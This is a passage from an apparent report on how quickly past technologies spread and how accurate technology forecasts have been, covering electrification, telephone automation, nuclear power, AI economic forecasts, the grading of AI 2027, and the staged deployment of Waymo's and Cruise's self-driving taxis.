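The history of electrification fits the J-curve only loosely. In the figures that Devine reproduces, American manufacturers' output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then recovered about half of the loss by 1929. This resembles a J-curve, but over two-fifths of the fall came before 1889, when electric motors accounted for well under 1% of factory power. David and Wright also reject a purely technological explanation of the productivity surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to prices in general, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier,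 which gave employers a new reason to use labor efficiently. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, which compares the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, found no general boost to productivity as electric power spread. The redesigned factory was probably a large part of the American surge, but electric motors did not produce a similar surge everywhere they were adopted.

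### Ninety years to automate one task

Most factories belonged to separate owners, who had to buy machines and power from others. The American telephone company AT&T, by contrast, ran most of the country's network, made its own equipment and had plenty of capital. Yet AT&T took most of a century to automate the work of its operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard.

Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919 (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). Dial service had reached 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The company closed its last manual exchange in 1978.

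The first thirty years of delay were partly due to technical problems. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble, so AT&T had to find another way to do each of these jobs. It also had to replace telephones, reissue directories, rewire exchanges and teach the public to dial. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, which they could not do with a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T added letters next to the numbers.

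Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a company in this position might change nothing for years. Call switching is one task that interacts with many others, such as billing. For each of those activities, the company saves ½α by automating the switching and another ½α by automating the activity's own task. It also saves β if both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic. If it automates the switching alone, it gains ½α and loses β. When β is larger than ½α, this loses money even if the machines are free, so replacing one task at a time is not a cheap way to begin. If the company automates everything, it gains α and keeps β, but it must pay for new equipment throughout the business.

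Over the next sixty years, the timing of conversion depended more on a town's size. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about two million for 2,000 subscribers and a billion for 45,000, so operators' work became disproportionately harder in cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least partly converted, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. Catalina had about 2,000 residents when it converted.

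Telephone exchanges were also slow to automate in countries where a state postal service ran the telephones, so AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly may not explain its slowness. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

When a city converted to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of operators there fell by nearly half. Those who remained handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, and were older on average. The numbers of managers and quality-control staff rose slightly from a low base. Automation removed most of the routine work but created far too few supervisory jobs to employ the people it displaced. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that women who were operators when their exchange converted were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid work or to have no job. Younger women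 entering the workforce found other jobs.

### Technologies that spread quickly

American farmers adopted hybrid corn, a cross between different strains that gives higher yields, much faster than factories adopted motors. Large-scale commercial use began in the early 1930s, and the seed spread rapidly through the Corn Belt. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a separate logistic curve to each state and smaller farming district. That let him describe each area with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it spread and where it levelled off.

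The starting dates differed because a hybrid that did well in one place might not suit another. Breeders had to develop varieties for each area, and seed companies had to start selling there. Griliches attributed the timing to how profitable each market was for them. Once the seed was available, adoption was faster and eventually more widespread where it raised farmers' profits most. His follow-up article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), also attributes the geographic differences to profitability. Many farmers who looked slow to adopt were in places where the seed arrived late or offered little benefit.

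Looking back on this work, Griliches wrote that he had not been entirely happy with the logistic curve, because in that formula adoption depends only on time. He had also tried a version in which adoption depended directly on profit. A forecaster who extends an S-curve has the same problem, because they must assume that the product will stay about as worthwhile as it was when the data were collected.

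Farmers could plant hybrid seed without reorganising their farms. Similarly, Feigenbaum and Gross write that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without much change in how doctors practised.

Most adults in rich countries owned a smartphone within about a decade of the iPhone's launch in 2007. They already carried a mobile phone, paid a monthly bill for it and replaced it every few years. The networks and websites were in place too. Buyers didn't need an employer's permission or a colleague's cooperation, and they could make calls as before while learning the other features. Banks and taxi firms had to reorganize much more before they could run their businesses through an app.

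A technology can also spread quickly because a slower one came before it. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) collects American surveys of technology use at work. The share of people using a computer at work rose from 25% in 1984 to 56% in 2003. The share using the internet rose from 16% in 1997 to 42% in 2001, a pace that generative AI has roughly matched so far. The internet spread quickly in large part because employers had already spent twenty years installing computers.

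### What caused the delays

Cost delayed adoption in all of these cases, but the price of the new machine was often a small part of the total. The owner of a working steam plant compared the full cost of an electric factory with the running costs of a steam plant already paid for. Electricity prices also mattered. According to David and Wright, factory electrification gained real momentum in the years after 1914–17, when utilities' charges fell substantially in real terms.

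Complementary investment is spending on the other things a technology needs to be useful, and often someone other than the adopter has to make it. When shops adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s, they also needed computers and stock-control software, and their suppliers had to print codes on the packaging. Shops and suppliers each had a reason to wait, because scanners and printed codes are of little use until both are common.

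Even an organisation that can afford all the equipment needs time to reorganise. In the 1960s the US Internal Revenue Service brought in computers to process tax returns. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, it also had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers, move work from local branches to central offices and review how the whole agency operated.

Skills were scarce because the first adopters had nobody to copy. Architects and engineers had to work out how to design electric factories separately for each kind of industry. In 1905 the utility Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and do the engineering for free, because a motor raised output only if somebody knew how to use it.

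Regulation both hindered and encouraged automation at AT&T. The company needed regulators' approval to change its prices, which was awkward when automation replaced wages with capital costs. But regulators also limited its profits to a percentage of its capital, which gave it a reason to buy expensive switches.

Falling prices help with the first of these problems but much less with the rest. Even if motors had been free, factories would still have needed new layouts to use them. For this reason, the economist Raghuram Rajan predicts in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* that AI will spread slowly outside a few sectors such as software, and he cites the telephone operators as an example.

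### The inventions missing from the record

Historians mostly measure the spread of technologies that succeeded. Supersonic airliners never reached half of all passengers, so they have no adoption time to measure. AT&T's Picturephone, a video telephone that went on sale in 1970, also failed to spread and found few customers. Suppose ten inventions look equally promising, but four spread after 45 years and the other six never do. A historian who studies the four will report an average lag of 45 years, but a forecaster looking at all ten at the start should have expected most of them to fail. The measured lags are therefore conditional forecasts of how long a technology takes if it eventually spreads.

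The choice of case studies introduces the opposite bias, toward slow adoption. Electrification and the telephone exchange are famous partly because they took so long to spread, and historians have less to explain when everybody adopts a technology in five years. Large datasets such as Comin and Hobijn's reduce this problem, but they still include only technologies that became important.

The finding that newer technologies spread faster may also be somewhat exaggerated. Forty years after an invention, researchers can observe adoption lags of ten or thirty years but not sixty, because the slowest countries have not adopted it yet. This could make the most recent technologies seem to spread faster than they do, but it can't explain an acceleration that was already under way in the nineteenth century.

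Even for a single successful technology, the measured delay depends on the starting date. Electric motors passed half of American factory drive capacity by 1919, 40 years after Edison's light bulb and 36 years after a motor probably first drove factory machinery. Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, which for electricity they take to be the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls, so their delay is 23 years.

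## How accurate have technology forecasts been?

A few researchers have checked how many old technology forecasts came true. Their answers range from 14% to 89%, largely because they counted different things as a success. Unlike historians measuring how long a technology took to spread, the forecasters had to commit themselves before they knew whether it would.

### Three studies of old forecasts

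In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight judges from a range of scientific fields to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. The lowest rating was "What?", the middle one was "Not Yet", and the top two were "Okay" and then "Bingo". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

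*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that judges rated about 45% of the forecasts correct. They gave high marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the lowest to the forecast of human hibernation for months or years. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were right in computing and communications, compared with at most 50% in any other field.

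Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much higher score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%. Muehlhauser reasons that they must have thought the items on the main list were even more likely, which would make them badly overconfident. He admits that the book is ambiguous, since Kahn and Wiener also deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

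Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a more favourable result. They took 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five sources written in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists assessed the forecasts in their own fields. The scientists counted a forecast as true if any technologically developed country had a fully tested system by 2020, or if one was on sale or in experimental use. They could also give partial credit.

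The average score was 0.76. By another measure, 81% of the forecasts were at least half true. Kott and Perconti reached 89% by counting every forecast that pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still attracting funding, even if nobody had built the predicted system. Like Albright, they found that forecasts about information were more accurate. Forecasts about sensing, communications, command and cyberwarfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

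*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a stricter test. According to Kott and Perconti, a forecast passed if the year it gave was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 passed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. About 38% to 39% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14% of those that looked further ahead did.

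### Why the scores differ

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | An average rating of "Okay" or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, predicted in the 1990s, mostly for 2020 | A tested, commercial or experimental system anywhere, with partial credit | 76% on average |
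| Fye and colleagues | Dated forecasts about many technologies | The event happens within 30% of the time horizon, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |

Suppose a forecaster wrote in 1995 that armies would have a robot scout vehicle by 2020. If a company first sold one in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they allow an error of 30% of the 25-year forecast period, or seven and a half years, and 2008 is twelve years early. If the vehicle first appeared in 2024, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as false, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a success.

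The choice of forecasts also affects the accuracy score. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to assess, which probably raised the score. Their list also includes opposing predictions about laser weapons, so at least one side was almost certain to get some credit. One source expected no such weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy another aircraft.

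Even a well-designed score is hard to interpret unless we know how difficult the questions were. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for studies that would show whether forecasts ten or more years ahead are reliable. He found several, including all three above, and concluded that he could learn little from them. Old forecasts are often vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and few studies compared the forecasts with a simple alternative such as extending a trend.

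In one small study, researchers predicted in 1981 that nine developments in mental health care would happen over the next 30 years and that nine others would not. According to Kott and Perconti, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Coin tosses would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, but their 72% should be compared with the 50% that coin tosses would average.

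### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of adoption

Kott and Perconti deliberately scored forecasts on whether a technology was ready, not on whether armies had adopted it, so their 76% is a score for forecasts of capability. Armies often wait to buy a new weapon until they need it, so adoption depends on politics as well as engineering.

Kahn and Wiener's list included both forecasts of what people would learn to do and forecasts of how they would use technology they already had. The forecast of human hibernation failed because nobody learned how to do it. The forecast that people would use nuclear explosives for mining and excavation was also among the four worst rated, even though the explosives already existed in 1967.

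Researchers have rarely scored adoption forecasts separately. One exception is TechCast, a long-running project whose experts estimate when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that, by TechCast's own checks, the average error of its ten-year forecasts was +3/−1 years. Even a three-year error would narrowly pass the test that Fye and colleagues used. However, TechCast apparently relied on expert opinion, not sales figures, to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

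### Nuclear power in the United States

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear generating capacity by 2000. In *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the government's Energy Information Administration, Gielecki and Hewlett put actual capacity at 99 gigawatts, about an eighth of the low end of the forecast. Utilities had ordered no new plants since 1978, so capacity had little room to grow before 2000.

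Officials cut the forecast repeatedly, but it remained too high. The Commission's low estimate in 1974 was still 850 gigawatts, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory records that another federal agency reduced it to 625 a year later. In 1979 GAO, Congress's auditor, published a projection of 340 gigawatts, based on what the government had expected before that year's accident at the Three Mile Island reactor.

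For the 1972 forecast to come true, utilities would have had to order reactors even faster than they did during the boom of 1965 to 1973, when they ordered an average of 23 a year. If they had kept ordering at that rate until 1990 and finished every reactor, at about a gigawatt each, the country would have had roughly 600 gigawatts.

Instead, reactors became much more expensive. The table compares utilities' first estimates with what the plants cost in the end, excluding finance charges.

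| Construction began | First estimate, 1982 dollars per kilowatt | Actual cost, 1982 dollars per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 298 | 623 |
| 1970–71 | 404 | 1,407 |
| 1976–77 | 794 | 2,132 |

Utilities learned to expect higher costs, but the costs rose faster than the estimates. The final cost of a plant was about 14% above even the estimate made when it was 90% complete. Utilities had moved to large reactors before they had much experience with small ones, and the savings they expected from size did not appear. Most reactors were custom-built, so engineers could not cut costs by repeating a design.

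Regulation also raised the cost of nuclear power. After accidents at Browns Ferry in 1975 and Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators required more inspections, new procedures and safer equipment. The average plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990. A typical plant with one reactor had one oversight employee for every 23 production workers in 1978, and almost one for every production worker by 1990. Human supervision grew as the technology matured, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to with AI, but the added supervision also helped make nuclear power less competitive.

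No reactor ordered after 1973 was built, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't explain why orders declined. Growth in electricity demand had also slowed, from 8.3% a year between 1950 and 1973 to 2.9% a year over the next two decades. Between 1973 and 2000, electricity use would have grown more than eightfold at the earlier rate but roughly doubled at the later one.

The reactors themselves worked. In 1993 they supplied 21% of American electricity and ran more reliably than they had in the 1980s. A forecaster who had predicted only that large reactors could generate power for the grid would have been right.

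### Mobile phones

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko writes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that forecasts are generally too optimistic, with exceptions. Mobile phones, like computers before them, succeeded more than even some of their inventors and promoters expected.

Falling prices can cause this kind of underestimate. Suppose 1% of households would pay £2,000 for a mobile phone, and 60% would pay £100. A forecaster who measures demand while phones cost £2,000 will predict that 1% of households will buy one. If the price later falls to £100, the forecast will be too low by a factor of 60, even though the forecaster measured demand correctly at the original price.

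Albright describes a loop in which better performance makes new uses possible, while lower costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements. He thinks such trends, already visible in 1967, made the computing forecasts accurate, and he advises forecasters to look for similar ones. The nuclear industry also expected savings, but they never came, so forecasters should look for costs that are already falling.

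### The growth forecasts of 2016 and 2017

Consultancies and banks published large estimates of AI's economic value well before ChatGPT. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) collects several. In 2016 Accenture estimated that AI could raise annual American growth in 2035 from 2.6% to 4.6%. In 2017 PwC estimated that AI could make world output in 2030 as much as 14% higher, a gain of $15.7 trillion.

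Neither date has arrived, but growth so far gives the forecasts little support. The American economy grew by an average of about 2.4% a year over the ten years to 2025, which included the slump of 2020. That is slightly below the 2.6% Accenture expected for 2035 without AI. PwC's figure would have required about one percentage point of extra growth every year from 2017. If AI had added nothing by the end of 2026, it would have to add about 3.3 points a year to catch up by the end of 2030. Most of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect much slower growth than this would require, at least in the United States.

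Two older forecasts reached their target date in 2025. In 2015, Bank of America Merrill Lynch predicted that robotics and AI would have an annual "impact value" of $14 trillion to $33 trillion within ten years. In 2013, the McKinsey Global Institute predicted $10 trillion to $25 trillion a year by 2025 for a wider group of technologies. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion in 2025. That figure covers only one company, and it excludes robots and any value customers gained beyond what they paid. But even if each dollar of that revenue had created $100 of value, the total would be $2 trillion, a seventh of the bank's lowest figure.

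Forecasters at the time disagreed enormously. In a report funded by Facebook, the Analysis Group put AI's economic impact at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over the whole decade from 2016. The bank's lowest figure for a single year is almost five times the top of that range. Some of the gap exists because the bank included robotics. "Impact value" is too vague a term to determine which estimate was closer using official statistics.

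### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on 2026

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). Kokotajlo predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then systems in which several AI agents check each other's work, and finally useful AI assistants in 2026. All of these appeared, mostly around when he predicted. Some things happened sooner than he expected. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had predicted mid-2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*).

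*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) scored 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024. It rated 19 completely right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The share rated completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. These scores are rough because one person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The scorer also thought the technical predictions were generally better than the social ones, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor concluded.

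Kokotajlo's social predictions overestimated some effects of AI and underestimated others. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, and he expected political groups to retreat into separate versions of the internet. He told Collier that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, though he was unsure how much of it goes unnoticed. He also underestimated how many people would use AI. In the essay, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions. He also predicted that growth in chatbot users would slow in 2024 because companies would already have reached most of the people who were interested.

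He was therefore too cautious about use and too confident about one of its effects. Others also misjudged AI's effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that many people expected AI to soon manipulate elections, which did not happen, while few foresaw how many people would treat chatbots as companions.

### The scoring of AI 2027

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. For each measurable prediction they estimated how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario, and they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. In a preliminary update in July, they raised that estimate to about 75%.

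The scenario predicts superintelligence in December 2027, 32 months after its publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 49 months, which moves the date to about May 2029. At 75%, the date would be around November 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought progress would be somewhat slower than this simple calculation suggests, because they expected slower growth in computing power and research staff.

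The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The AI Futures Project averaged by category, so that computing power did not dominate, and got 58% to 66%. Using the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project chose sensibly, since it cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies buy. Still, the choice of average changes the result as much as the five months of new data did.

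An outside tally, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), found in April that 27 of 53 predictions were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four were behind. Most of the rest were just beginning to come true or were too early to test. Some dangerous abilities had arrived early. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before AI gains comparable hacking skills in the scenario.

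Other forecasters also overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated revenue for 2025. In a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. Revenue at the leading AI companies was about twice what they expected. A writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence, who had registered her own predictions in December 2024, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

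The assessment of *AI 2027* changed again in November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In February, AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures that lagged behind the scenario.

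The November figure describes one measure at one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so it does not show that AI as a whole is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Still, it shows how wrong a careful recent forecast can be. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's own model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The group now expects AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

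### What a forecaster may infer

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it. This does not refute the common belief that technology forecasts are too optimistic, because comparing predicted and actual dates leaves out events that never happened, such as human hibernation. Historians' measurements of adoption lag have the same limitation. Most of the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list had not arrived by 2000, so their errors were mainly optimistic.

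Studies that start from a list of predictions also miss technologies that appeared but were not predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study. If forecasters in the 1990s overlooked ten important military technologies, their score would still be 0.76. The record therefore supports only the conclusion that a specific invention on a forecaster's list is more likely to arrive late or never than the forecaster thinks. The list as a whole may still leave out much of what is coming.

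AI forecasters have more reason than most to worry about being too cautious. A retrospective quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that two earlier models of AI progress were close on company spending and computing power per dollar. But they assumed that better algorithms would make AI training 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of 3.7 and 243.

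Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when, so the method should depend on the question. A forecaster might ask insurers whether they would ever let an AI agent settle claims, and use data on costs and early adoption to estimate the date. *Case Studies On Forecasting For Innovative Technologies* (2015), which examines forecasts of the cost and spread of medical technologies, found that frequent revision improves accuracy. But the nuclear forecasts show that revision is not enough if each new estimate stays too close to the last.

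There is very little evidence about how accurately people forecast the supervision of AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that *AI 2027* was broadly right about how closely people would supervise personal assistants and coding agents in 2025. But they were grading predictions they had helped make, and those predictions covered a single year, so the result gives little reason to trust anyone's forecast of how closely people will supervise AI in 2035.

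## What happened to the forecasts for self-driving cars?

Self-driving cars arrived later than most of the companies building them predicted, and they still work in only a few places. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, now runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities, but in 2018 it was planning for roughly ten times as many daily trips as it provides today. The deployment of self-driving cars is also the fullest record so far of people giving an AI system more freedom in steps, and sometimes taking it back.

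### What the companies predicted

In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. He spoke as California's governor signed a law on testing the cars. Google's cars had already driven 300,000 miles with staff ready to take over. Other companies soon made forecasts too.

| Date | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
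| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected members of the public rode in Phoenix in 2017, with an employee at the wheel; driverless rides opened to everyone there in October 2020 |
| August 2013 | Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | Several self-driving models ready for sale by 2020 | In 2020 Nissan sold only driver assistance |
| August 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | A car with no steering wheel or pedals in large-scale taxi service in 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
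| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and people still drove nearly all its cars |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
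| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars built in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | 4,488 cars and more than half a million trips a week in November 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's taxi service began in June 2025; about 20 cars ran without staff on board a year later |

Brin's forecast is the best of these. The test that Fye and colleagues used allows an error of 30% of the forecast period, which would have given him until early 2019. His forecast passes only if a car with an employee in the driver's seat counts as self-driving.

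Most of these people were raising money or selling cars, so their forecasts were partly promises. People also remember bold forecasts that failed better than cautious ones. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said that nobody in the industry was close to building a car that could drive anywhere in any conditions, and nobody has built one yet.

Early demonstrations probably misled people because rare problems seldom show up in them. A car that meets a situation it can't handle once every 1,000 miles, on average, would still complete a 50-mile demonstration without trouble about 95% of the time. But Waymo's taxi fleet drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At one such situation every 1,000 miles, it would have met about 33,000 of them.

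### Two ways to remove the driver

Tesla sells driver assistance that works almost everywhere, but the owner has to watch the road and take over when the car makes a mistake. This form of supervision is monitoring with intervention. Tesla's Autopilot software began steering customers' cars on highways in 2015, and later versions also drive on city streets. Tesla can sell such a system long before it is reliable enough to work alone, and the company learns from its customers' driving.

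The weakness of this route is that it relies on the owner to pay attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, after the federal safety regulator concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

Google had run into the same problem ten years earlier. In 2013 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways and filmed the employees on their commutes. Some put on make-up or used their phones, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said these tests persuaded the company to give up on driver assistance.

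Waymo therefore set out to remove the driver completely, but only within a small operating domain (the places and conditions in which the car may drive without a person in control), and then to widen that domain. The company is responsible for the driving from the start, and passengers can sleep. But Waymo had to spend years and billions of dollars before it had anything to sell.

Self-driving cars needed human supervisors during testing, and even professionals can lose concentration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee at the wheel was looking at her phone. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

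### Waymo's stages

Waymo started with safety drivers, employees who watch the road and take over when necessary. In 2017 it let selected members of the public ride in the suburbs of Phoenix, and later that year it began testing there with nobody in the driver's seat. California gave it permission to do the same in 2018 (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*). That December, Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix, but it kept safety drivers in the cars. It opened a driverless service to the general public almost two years later, in an area with wide roads and dry weather.

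California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public. A briefing paper from the California State Assembly suggests that many companies get stuck between these steps. Thirty-six had a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and only six had received one to test without a driver.

In each new city, Waymo repeats a shorter version of the same sequence. In Austin in 2024, its own staff rode first, then other Google employees, and the public was due to follow (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet's robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*). In some cities Waymo now takes only a few months to go from mapping the streets to charging for rides, though Claims Journal (2026) reports much slower progress where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Waymo operated commercially in three cities at the start of 2025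 and in 15 by October 2026.

When a driverless car stops because its software can't determine how to proceed, remote staff help by answering a query from the car or suggesting a path. The car still does the driving. People therefore supervise only the exceptions, which the car's software usually identifies.

### Cruise's withdrawal in 2023

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her, and then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

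California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV said Cruise had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. Two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. It returned to some cities in May 2024 with safety drivers, but in December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The crash alone might have delayed Cruise by a few months, since another driver caused the first collision. But a regulator that lets a system do more as its record improves has to rely on the company for much of that record. Once officials thought Cruise had withheld part of it, they had little reason to trust the rest.

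### Growth and the one-million target

| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 50,000 |
| August 2024 | More than 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "More than half a million" |

Waymo's rides grew fivefold between May 2024 and April 2025, doubling about every five months. The next doubling took eleven months, as Levin reported in March 2026 in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

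In *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (December 2025), Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In February 2026 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told Bloomberg that it would pass a million. But on 17 November the company still gave its weekly figure as more than half a million.

That figure may be out of date. In September, Waymo averaged about 357,000 rides a week in California alone. Fleet figures in *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) put about 55% of Waymo's cars in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. If cars elsewhere were as busy, the national total would have been about 650,000 rides a week. They were probably less busy, because Waymo had only just opened in many of the other cities. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, also expects Waymo's next official count to be about 650,000, and gives it only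 a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 880,000.

Waymo will therefore almost certainly miss the target by a wide margin. Mawakana was forecasting less than eleven months ahead, whereas Fields and Zimmer were forecasting about five years ahead in 2016.

The number of cars explains part of the shortfall. Half a million rides a week is about 111 for each of the fleet's 4,488 cars, so a million would take about 9,000 cars at the same rate. The fleet grew by only 16% between Waymo's June and November recall filings. Expansion is also expensive. The division of Alphabet (Google's parent company) that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

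Slower growth might mean that Waymo is approaching the top of its S-curve, but an S-curve assumes a fixed ceiling. Waymo's ceiling rises when it enters a new city or starts driving on a new kind of road, and falls when it has to withdraw from either.

### California's figures for summer 2026

California requires robotaxi companies to report their operations in unusual detail. Hubbard's analysis of the third quarter of 2026 gives these figures for Waymo:

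| Measure | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million | Down 3% |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million | Up 18% |
| Share of miles with no passenger | 47.9% | Up from 41.1% |
| Collisions, including the slightest contact | 201 | Down from 291 |
| Stops for remote help | 161,824 | Unchanged per mile |

July and August were weak, but September was Waymo's busiest month yet in the state, with 1.53 million rides. To explain the empty miles, Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers or been preparing new areas, and that its cars may also have been badly placed after a long closure of its freeway service.

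The collision rate fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data. The cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters. That is about four stops per 100 rides. Stops per ride rose because empty cars need help too, even though the cars were no worse at driving.

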